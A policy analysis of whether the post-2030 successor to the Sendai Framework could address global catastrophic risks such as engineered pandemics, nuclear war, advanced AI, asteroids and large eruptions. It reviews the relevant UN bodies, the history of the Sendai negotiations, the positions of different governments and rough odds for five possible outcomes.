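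Health diplomats do not seem to regard disaster agencies as natural partners. In the resolution adopting the Pandemic Agreement, governments named the UN's environment and food agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health as relevant organisations for preventing outbreaks. The list is open-ended but does not include UNDRR. In October 2026 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to three, after the United States and a few others blocked consensus, according to allAfrica (2026). A July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), calls coordination beyond the health sector essential, but its paragraph on who should collaborate mentions WHO, financial institutions, companies and charities, and not disaster agencies.

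The successor to the Sendai Framework could fill a gap in health planning. Hospitals need electricity, clean water, food deliveries and staff who can get to work, but health ministers control none of these. Disaster ministries already plan for losing them in a storm.

### Why weapons stay in separate forums

Unlike any disaster agency, the 15-member UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, provided none of its five permanent members vetoes them. In 2004 it required all countries to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace. But it did not pass its first resolution on the COVID-19 pandemic until 1 July 2020, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention WHO.

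The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows peaceful research on dangerous pathogens, including most of the work that could lead to an accident. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. If the Council finds that a violation has put a country in danger, the other parties must help that country on request. No country has ever asked for this help, and the parties have never agreed on how to request it or who would deliver it.

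Several treaties deal with nuclear weapons, but none of them requires governments to plan how to feed people after a nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 bans the weapons altogether, but none of the nine states that have them has joined. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

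States have understandable reasons for keeping weapons out of disaster talks. A government that publishes how its cities would cope with an attack also tells an enemy where to aim. Nuclear powers rely on deterrence and are reluctant to discuss its failure in a forum where nearly all other states lack nuclear weapons. Keeping weapons out also protects cooperation between disaster officials, who can often work together when diplomats cannot. In August 2025, three months after a short war with Pakistan and with the two countries' water treaty suspended, India still warned Pakistan of coming floods. Such warnings might become harder to send if every disaster meeting included an argument about missiles.

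But these reasons apply mainly to causes, such as who has the weapons and who might use them. The consequences are easier to share because a country can plan for losing its imported grain without accusing anyone.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna already supports both security and disaster work. Its worldwide network of stations detects the vibrations of nuclear explosions, and the same instruments pick up earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, its member states allowed it to send data to tsunami warning centres. This arrangement works even though the treaty isn't in force, probably because tsunami warnings don't reveal any country's secrets.

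Research on the effects of nuclear war could provide another link. In December 2024, the General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the physical effects and social consequences of such a war. Britain, France and Russia voted against the panel, which suggests that even studying the consequences can be politically sensitive. The panel's report is due in 2027 and should appear just as talks on the successor begin. Disaster planners could use its findings on harvests and public health without taking a position on disarmament.

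### New bodies for AI

AI had no dedicated UN body of this kind until August 2025, when the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as promised in the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals, not as delegates. Their job is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, without telling governments what to do.

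The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss AI policy. Governments scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the Dialogue nor the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers military AI, and neither can regulate a company or respond to an emergency.

Some of the more direct work is happening outside the UN. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such a channel could matter a great deal if, for example, an AI system disrupted networks in one country and its government suspected the other of an attack.

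The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, a wider group of countries would agree on principles covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Other governments have yet to negotiate the proposal.

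These venues are much better placed than UNDRR to stop a dangerous AI system from being built or released. They bring together the governments and experts closest to the technology, and some of them may eventually receive information that companies do not publish. UNDRR has no comparable expertise, and holding a second discussion of AI safety under the disaster framework would waste time.

However, a warning passed only between Washington and Beijing does not help a hospital in Nairobi. If a faulty AI system spread through the software that many countries use to run their power grids, countries outside the channel would need to know quickly that the failure was spreading, how to disconnect the software and how long power cuts might last. The compact's rules on disclosing incidents might meet part of this need. The successor to Sendai could then ask countries to pass such notices on to their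 disaster agencies and to plan for running essential services by hand.

The scientific panel offers a simpler link. UNDRR and the International Science Council could use the panel's yearly summary when they update their catalogue of hazards. That would give the catalogue a respected source on AI without requiring disaster scientists to become experts in it.

### The asteroid groups as a working case

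Governments have already built a strong link for one rare global hazard, asteroid impacts. After a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, the UN backed the creation of two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network connects observatories and institutions that track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that could try to deflect one. The UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs passes warnings on to governments.

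The groups work from agreed thresholds:

- The warning network issues a notice if an object more than about 10 metres wide has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth.
- The space agencies start to consider missions if an object over 50 metres wide has a greater than 1% chance of hitting within 50 years.
- Governments should start to prepare on the ground if an object over 20 metres wide has a greater than 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.

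In 2025 the network issued a warning about asteroid 2024 YR4, as intended, when the estimated chance of an impact passed the first threshold. The estimate peaked at about 3%, well below the 10% at which disaster agencies would have started detailed planning. A real event has therefore tested the link between astronomers and space agencies, but not the last step, from astronomers to the people who would evacuate a city.

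Governments could not simply copy these thresholds for an engineered virus or an AI system, which would be much harder to track than an asteroid. Large volcanic eruptions are easier to track. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. Satellites can measure the gas within days, months before harvests fail. Governments could agree that an eruption above a set level of sulphur dioxide would automatically start a joint review of food stocks by UNDRR and the UN's food agencies. The level might be three times Pinatubo's, for illustration, but volcanologists would need to choose a better figure. Such a trigger would help governments use the months before hunger begins to prepare, when they might otherwise still be arguing about whether there was a problem.

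### An engineered pandemic that disrupts food

Suppose that in 2033 a small group alters a virus and releases it in several airports. Within weeks, port workers fall ill in countries that export much of the world's grain. Ships wait offshore, prices rise, and some governments ban food exports. Many institutions would have a role in responding.

| Stage | Who acts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
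| Before the release | National regulators oversee laboratories, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapon | No international body inspects laboratories or reviews risky experiments in advance |
| First cases | A health ministry notifies WHO | WHO can ask for information but cannot force a government to give it |
| Declaration | WHO's Director-General declares a pandemic emergency | The declaration does not start any plan for food, power or transport |
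| Search for the source | Police investigate, and the UN Secretary-General can send experts if a member state asks | Doctors and investigators have no agreed international procedure for sharing samples |
| Vaccines | Companies develop them and national regulators approve them | Governments have not agreed on the annex for sharing pathogens and vaccines |
| Food trade | UN agencies publish stocks and prices, and the World Food Programme buys food for the hungry | No agency can order exporters to sell or ports to stay open |
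| Local supply | Disaster ministries, cities and aid groups distribute food | Few plans combine a food shortage with rules that keep people apart |

COVID-19 was a mild example of what the last two rows describe. About twenty countries restricted food exports in early 2020, and by the end of that year some 400,000 seafarers were stuck on ships because they could not travel home. The world avoided a general food shortage because grain stocks were high. A deadlier virus in a year of poor harvests could cause one.

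Governments have made some progress on food security. In 2022, World Trade Organization members agreed not to ban exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian purposes. The G20's Agricultural Market Information System, set up in 2011, tracks wheat, maize, rice and soybeans and can bring officials together when market conditions look dangerous. Neither arrangement protects a country that normally buys its grain on the market and suddenly can't.

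Some of the gaps in the table exist because only governments can open their laboratories to inspectors or lift an export ban, and a voluntary disaster framework would not make them do so. Other gaps exist because nobody has the standing job of combining the information that different bodies hold. WHO knows how sick the port workers are, the food agencies know how much grain is waiting, and the disaster ministry knows which districts will run out first. The Secretary-General could still set up a temporary group, as António Guterres did in 2022, but it would lack the standing authority of an Emergency Platform.

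A disaster framework could help most within countries. It could call for the health, agriculture, transport and disaster ministries to write a joint plan for an epidemic that also cuts food imports. The plan would settle practical questions, such as which port workers get protective equipment first and how to hand out rations without drawing crowds. Small countries often depend on the same port as their neighbours, so they could write these plans together.

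### Could UNDRR coordinate?

UNDRR already brings other agencies together as chair of the UN Senior Leadership Group on Disaster Risk Reduction for Resilience. At the group's 11th meeting, in July 2026, 36 UN entities adopted updated targets for 2030 and priorities for joint work in 2026–2027. The UN's resident coordinators, who lead its country teams, also take part, so the group has a route from headquarters to national governments.

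In a policy brief for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's 2024 presidency, researchers proposed that the G20's working group on disaster risk reduction create a separate agenda on global catastrophic risk and a task force that would include UNDRR. The working group would also help bring these risks into the post-2030 Sendai Framework. The researchers cited a 2020 survey that found gaps in international arrangements for large volcanic eruptions, advanced AI and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet).

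The brief makes a reasonable case that existing arrangements are fragmented, but a less convincing one that UNDRR should take charge. The researchers themselves warn of conflicts over mandates between institutions, and they suggest the G20 could respond by setting the agenda and leaving most of the work to others. Another coordinating group can also easily end up as an extra meeting for the same officials. The brief's list of gaps is dated too, because the UN has since created its AI bodies.

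The July 2026 meeting is also mixed evidence. According to UNDRR, Kamal Kishore told the group that the UN's work at country level still needed more coherence. The agreed priorities include early warning, recovery, housing, data and finance, but UNDRR's summary of them mentions neither pandemics nor AI. The group describes itself as a forum for aligning work, and it cannot direct WHO or the IAEA. Its members also spent much of the meeting discussing how to cope with shrinking budgets. Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed urged them to reduce duplication and argued that the UN works best with a "clear division of labour".

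People who fear duplication are right about most hazards. WHO has binding regulations and a network of national contacts who must report outbreaks. The IAEA has conventions on nuclear accidents and an emergency centre. If UNDRR issued separate warnings about outbreaks or nuclear accidents, a minister could receive different advice from two bodies at once.

Their objection is weaker for hazards that no existing body is responsible for. Governments have a good international system for warning airliners about volcanic ash, but no body has the job of preparing the world for failed harvests after a very large eruption. UNDRR could sensibly lead that work with the food agencies, since it would not be taking it from anyone. The objection is also weaker for consequences that many hazards share. WHO has no reason to plan for a month without electricity after a solar storm, and the AI panel has no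 reason to study grain stores.

The successor framework could name a lead body for each type of global hazard, and make UNDRR responsible for helping countries prepare for the loss of food, power and communications, whatever the cause. UNDRR would need agreements with the lead bodies on who sends which data and who speaks to governments first. These agreements might fail in a crisis if nobody had practised using them.

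The agencies could test this division of labour before 2030 at little cost. UNDRR could use one meeting of its leadership group to simulate a pandemic in 2033, giving each of the 36 entities a one-page summary of that morning's news. If nobody could say who should inform grain importers, negotiators would know that the successor framework needed to assign that task.

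## What governments are likely to accept

The way governments wrote the Sendai Framework is the best guide to what they might accept in its successor. They spent about three years on it, kept it voluntary, and dropped some of its more demanding passages.

### How governments negotiated Sendai

In December 2011 the General Assembly asked UNDRR (then UNISDR) to help develop a successor to the Hyogo Framework. Consultations with officials, scientists and civil society began in March 2012, and that December the Assembly decided to hold a world conference in Japan in early 2015. Governments began negotiating with one another only in July 2014, when a preparatory committee met in Geneva. The committee had a first draft to negotiate when it met again in November. In Sendai, delegates needed more than 30 hours of nearly continuous talks to finish, and they adopted the framework on 18 March 2015.

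Preparing the Sendai Framework took years, but negotiating it took only about eight months. An idea already in the first draft has a much better chance of being accepted than one a delegation raises at the conference, when tired negotiators are mostly looking for disputed words to remove.

Governments dropped the numerical targets while negotiating the Sendai Framework. The first draft set a target of reducing disaster deaths by "a given percentage", with the figure left blank. Governments never filled it in, and settled on the word "substantially". A percentage requires a reliable starting figure, which many countries lacked, and one great earthquake can make a country miss its target whatever its government has done. Donors also had reason to avoid a number in Target F, on international cooperation, because it would have been close to a promise of money. Governments would find it even harder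 to agree on a percentage for global catastrophic risk, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the current chance of an engineered pandemic.

Early drafts of the Sendai Framework also mentioned armed conflict, but the final text does not. The issue seems to have become tied to a dispute about people living under foreign occupation, and negotiators found it easier to drop both. Few of them would have denied that war makes floods and droughts deadlier. A proposal to mention nuclear war could easily fail because of a similar dispute, even if every delegation accepted the science.

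Agreeing on the indicators took another 23 months, and countries began reporting almost three years into a 15-year framework. If the successor takes effect in 2030 and follows the same schedule, the first figures will arrive around 2033. An indicator for global catastrophe could take longer, because experts would have less data to work with.

### The calendar to 2030

It is unclear whether the General Assembly has formally started the process for a successor. In February 2026, IRDR described the talks as "anticipated", which suggests they had no mandate then. The summary of resolution 80/137 in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* includes a repeated call to prevent and reduce disaster risk but mentions no conference or preparatory committee. The Assembly usually adopts its disaster resolution in the second half of December, so this year's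 text could still start the process.

The lack of a mandate would not yet be a bad sign. The Assembly decided to hold the Sendai conference 27 months before it opened, and the same lead time for a conference in March 2030 would put the decision in December 2027.

The main dates known or expected so far are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January–12 February 2027 | Conference in Manila on a binding treaty to protect people in disasters, with two more weeks in August if necessary |
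| During 2027 | Expected start of government talks on Sendai's successor |
| 25–27 May 2027 | Regional platform on disaster risk reduction for Europe and Central Asia, in Romania |
| Autumn 2027 | Formal start of talks on the agenda after the Sustainable Development Goals |
| Probably 2028 | Next Global Platform, if UNDRR keeps to the three-year interval of 2019, 2022 and 2025 |
| From September 2028 | General Assembly review of the Declaration on Future Generations |
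| 2030 | The Sendai Framework and the Sustainable Development Goals expire |

UNDRR has announced the Romanian meeting, and other regions usually hold their own platforms between the global ones. These regional meetings are probably the best place to introduce a new idea, because ministers often agree on priorities there before anyone drafts a global text.

The development talks will compete with the disaster talks for the same diplomats' time. A small country's mission in New York may have one diplomat covering disasters, climate and development. Koehler reports that informal discussion of the next development agenda has already begun in the European Union, the G20 and the BRICS group of large emerging economies. If governments decide to merge the two agreements, the disaster text will have to wait for the development text.

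### The vote on resolution 80/137

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its yearly disaster resolution without a vote. A year later the United States insisted on recording its opposition. The Second Committee approved the draft on 26 November 2025 by 177 votes to one, according to the UN roll call, and the full Assembly adopted it on 15 December by 181 to one, with no abstentions either time. Argentina and Israel, which had opposed or abstained on several of the committee's other texts, recorded no vote on this one in committee.

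The American vote is weak evidence of the country's views on disaster policy in particular. All 41 resolutions that the Assembly adopted from the Second Committee that day went to a vote, and the United States also cast the only vote against texts on climate change and desertification. An American delegate explained the general policy during a debate on trade, the day before the committee voted on disasters. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the delegate said that the United States would disengage from most of the committee's resolutions because they repeated the same disputes every year. The delegate wanted texts that were "short, actionable, and forward-looking" and thought the UN was wasting money on reports and conferences when it should concentrate on peace and security.

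This is a large change from Sendai. In 2015 the US delegation joined the consensus, and its *Statement in explanation of position* (2015) described the country as a strong supporter of the Hyogo Framework. A future administration could change the policy again before 2030, since the next presidential term begins in January 2029.

Other governments could adopt a successor over American objections, as they did with the declaration on pandemics in October 2026. For floods and earthquakes, they would lose some money and expertise, but the framework would work much as before. The loss would be greater for global catastrophic risk, because the United States has thousands of nuclear weapons and many of the leading AI companies. Other countries could still usefully prepare for the consequences, but an agreement to reduce the hazards themselves would be much weaker without the United States.

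The American complaint is also a useful guide to drafting. A single sentence asking countries to assess their worst cases would be actionable, but ten paragraphs on existential risk, followed by a new yearly report, would be the kind of text the delegate was complaining about.

### Less money for new tasks

UNDRR gets most of its income from voluntary contributions, which donors often reserve for particular projects. If the successor gave UNDRR a new task without funding, the agency would have to find a donor or move staff from other work. One government could therefore pay for a pilot on global catastrophic risk fairly easily, but a permanent programme would depend on that government staying interested.

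The UN as a whole is also shrinking. According to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion, largely following Guterres's proposal to cut resources by 15% and posts by almost 19%. The total is about 7% below the 2025 budget, so the 15% must be measured against a different baseline. For a new task, the staff cuts probably matter more than the budget cut, because the UN would need people to carry it out.

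UN80, a reform programme that Guterres launched in 2025, adds some uncertainty about which offices will do what. It aims to cut costs, reduce duplication and review the thousands of tasks that governments have given the UN. In its annual report for 2025, UNDRR embraced the programme but described multilateral institutions as "under unprecedented strain".

To cope with shrinking budgets, participants in the July 2026 meeting of 36 UN entities proposed a shared pool of experts whom countries could call on, according to UNDRR. Simon Springett, the UN's resident coordinator for Barbados and the Eastern Caribbean, said that small island states need regional arrangements because they have little money and few administrators. Regional arrangements would also be a sensible way to handle worst cases. For example, twelve islands could share one analysis of what happens if grain ships stop coming, and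 each could then work out how to distribute its own food.

Budget cuts support arguments for a broader agreement as well as a narrower one. They are a reason to avoid a new secretariat or a second global survey, but they also make it more attractive to make one set of preparations for losses that many hazards could cause.

### The failure to agree on drought

In August 2026, the governments that are parties to the UN Convention to Combat Desertification, a treaty on land and drought, spent two weeks in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, trying to agree on a global framework for drought. *Global drought framework stalled as impacts worsen* (Shagun, 2026) reports that they could not decide whether the framework should be a binding protocol, a voluntary agreement or something else. They had already failed to agree in Riyadh in 2024, and they have now postponed the decision to their next conference.

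The proposed measures were modest. Countries would have shared warning systems based on soil moisture and vulnerability data, prepared national drought plans and set up a channel for finance. A successor to Sendai that covered global catastrophe might ask for similar measures.

The severity of the problem did not produce an agreement either. Drought affected close to 30% of the world's land at the end of 2025, nearly three times the share in the 1990s, and several Central American countries declared emergencies in the same month as the talks. Governments failed to agree even though drought was drying out their own reservoirs, so better evidence about worst cases such as nuclear winter may not be enough to make them act, though advocates of including global catastrophic risk often assume it would be.

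The comparison is weaker on legal form. The drought talks take place under a binding treaty, so a protocol was a natural request that opponents had to resist. Disaster agreements have been voluntary since Yokohama in 1994, and most governments will probably expect the next one to be too. The Sendai talks also had a deadline, because the Hyogo Framework was about to expire. Delegates in Ulaanbaatar could postpone their decision with little immediate consequence, since no existing drought framework was about to lapse.

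The drought talks therefore suggest what could happen if advocates ask for binding rules or a new funding channel, since either request would start an argument that the voluntary framework has mostly avoided. The talks are poor evidence that a successor to Sendai will fail altogether.

### What different governments want

**Donors** generally want agreements they can support without promising new money. Developing countries can outvote them but cannot make them pay by doing so. In the trade debate of November 2025, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, proposed deleting four paragraphs, some of which criticised the EU's planned charge on carbon-intensive imports. Developing countries and others defeated the proposal by 103 votes to 54. The EU then abstained on the whole resolution and called for a return to consensus the following year.

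European governments did support the disaster resolution, and some may want to do more. Over 40 states belong to a Group of Friends for Disaster Risk Reduction, which would be an obvious place to look for sponsors. The group warned of "emerging and compounding risks" in a 2025 statement, Norway's *Second World Summit for Social Development*. But the statement concentrated on poverty, social protection and early warning, and even so, one member chose not to join it.

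**Disaster-prone developing countries** have the most influence over the first draft of the yearly disaster resolution. Iraq submitted the 2025 text for the Group of 77 and China, which represents about two thirds of the world's states. The resolution included a request to better understand risks from AI, so most developing countries have at least accepted that AI belongs somewhere in disaster policy.

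The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) calls poverty the greatest global challenge, and its members have good reason to worry about funding to reduce it. According to Xinhua's *UN report shows uneven, insufficient progress on SDGs* (2026), one person in ten still lives in extreme poverty, about 2.3 billion people lack reliable access to food, and development aid has fallen by a record amount. Many of these governments would probably see a target on existential risk as another task from rich countries that created much of the risk. If someone helped pay for it, a regional grain reserve would be easier to support because it would also help in an ordinary drought.

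The ministers also reaffirmed national sovereignty and non-interference. They insisted that governments should lead the UN80 reforms and that the body that created a mandate should be the one to review it. A government that holds these views is likely to agree to assess its own worst cases, but much less likely to let foreign reviewers inspect its grain stores or laboratories.

**Nuclear powers** are less hostile to disaster policy than their behaviour in disarmament talks might suggest. Seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted for the 2025 disaster resolution in committee, while the United States voted against it and Israel did not record a vote. But the resolution did not call for discussion of nuclear war. When the Assembly proposed a scientific study of nuclear war in 2024, Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

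In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Negotiators could repeat this in a preamble without asking for anything new. They would have more trouble if they asked nuclear powers to estimate how many people in other countries would starve after a nuclear war. A request to prepare for "severe disruption of global food supplies" would lead to much the same preparations and give those governments less to object to.

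**Leading AI states** disagree about the UN's role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China generally supports a larger role for the UN, and had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization two months earlier. The two governments have since opened their own channel for AI incidents, which suggests that the United States objects more to governance by an international body than to cooperation on AI risks.

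China, Britain and France voted for the disaster resolution that included a sentence on AI. Asking governments to understand the risks, or to plan for running hospitals and power grids when software fails, would be close to what these three have already accepted. A requirement to report on dangerous AI systems would be much harder for them to accept, because it would involve trade secrets and military advantage.

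Argentina's delegate reminded the Second Committee that the country had withdrawn from the Pact for the Future and its annexes. Advocates who present their proposal as carrying out the Pact would immediately lose Argentina's support and might irritate the United States. It may be better for them to use the Pact's wording without citing it.

### Five possible outcomes

The ranking below is a judgement, and the percentages are rough. Each percentage refers to the furthest step governments take, so a text with both a preamble reference and a target would count as a target. An extension of Sendai with no new wording would count as no mention.

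| Furthest step | Rough chance | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A reference in the preamble | 40% | The opening of the Pact for the Future |
| No mention | 35% | UNDRR's strategy for 2026–2030 |
| A request for a periodic global assessment | 15% | The UN's Global Risk Report |
| A capacity target | 8% | Target E, on disaster strategies |
| A separate instrument | 2% | The Manila conference |

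A reference in the preamble is the most likely outcome because it would require almost nothing of governments, and they have used similar words before. It could be as vague as "disasters with severe consequences worldwide". The General Assembly already recognises that hazards can trigger one another with effects at the global level, and negotiators often reuse wording from earlier resolutions to avoid a new dispute. If only the exact phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" counted, the most likely outcome would be no mention.

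The successor is nearly as likely not to mention global catastrophic risk at all, even if nobody opposes the idea. Most people preparing for the talks work on other things, and neither UNDRR's current strategy nor the scientists' draft plan discusses global catastrophe. Governments might also run out of time and extend Sendai for a few years. The existing scope clause would still cover most catastrophic hazards, so a determined ministry could work on them anyway.

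A periodic global assessment would be more useful than a phrase in the new framework and would require little of each government. The UN could build it on the Global Risk Report and ask scientists to cover causes, vulnerabilities and preparations as well as opinions. But the United States objects to the number of UN reports, the budget is shrinking, and the new Secretary-General who takes office in January 2027 may have other priorities. Governments would be more likely to accept the assessment if it came every five years and replaced an existing report. They might also prefer to request it in a separate resolution, much as they softened the proposed Emergency Platform into a request to the Secretary-General in 2024.

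A capacity target is less likely because governments would have to agree on both a commitment and a way to measure it. Even the easiest version, an addition to Target E, would mean extra reporting for ministries that already struggle with the present targets. A target for food reserves would be more valuable but would also raise the argument about who pays. Negotiators at Sendai left out percentages for much more familiar disasters, so governments are unlikely to accept a precise number for catastrophe preparedness.

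A separate instrument on global catastrophic risk is very unlikely to grow out of the disaster talks by 2030 (2%). The Manila treaty, on the protection of people in disasters, will have taken at least 20 years. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took up the subject in 2007 and finished its draft articles in 2016, and the conference to turn them into a treaty is in 2027. The United States has objected that some of the articles suggest new legal rights and duties, and has asked for clarification of the one on states' obligation to reduce disaster risk. A treaty on global catastrophic risk would raise the same objection, as well as all the difficulties of weapons and AI. Governments could still agree on a treaty for one hazard, such as AI, in another forum, but the 2% does not include that.

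A large disaster could change these odds quickly. The Indian Ocean tsunami killed over 200,000 people weeks before the Kobe conference of January 2005, and early warning became much more prominent there. COVID-19 led governments to start work on a pandemic treaty within two years. A serious AI incident or a very large eruption before 2030 could make a capacity target possible, although governments might respond only to the hazard that had just hurt them.

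A committed government could also improve the odds without a disaster. In March 2023 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to ask the International Court of Justice about states' obligations on climate change, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people. No government seems to have taken on a similar role for global catastrophic risk in the Sendai successor. A government that wanted the role would need a draft sentence and a few partners from different regions, preferably before the regional meetings of 2027.
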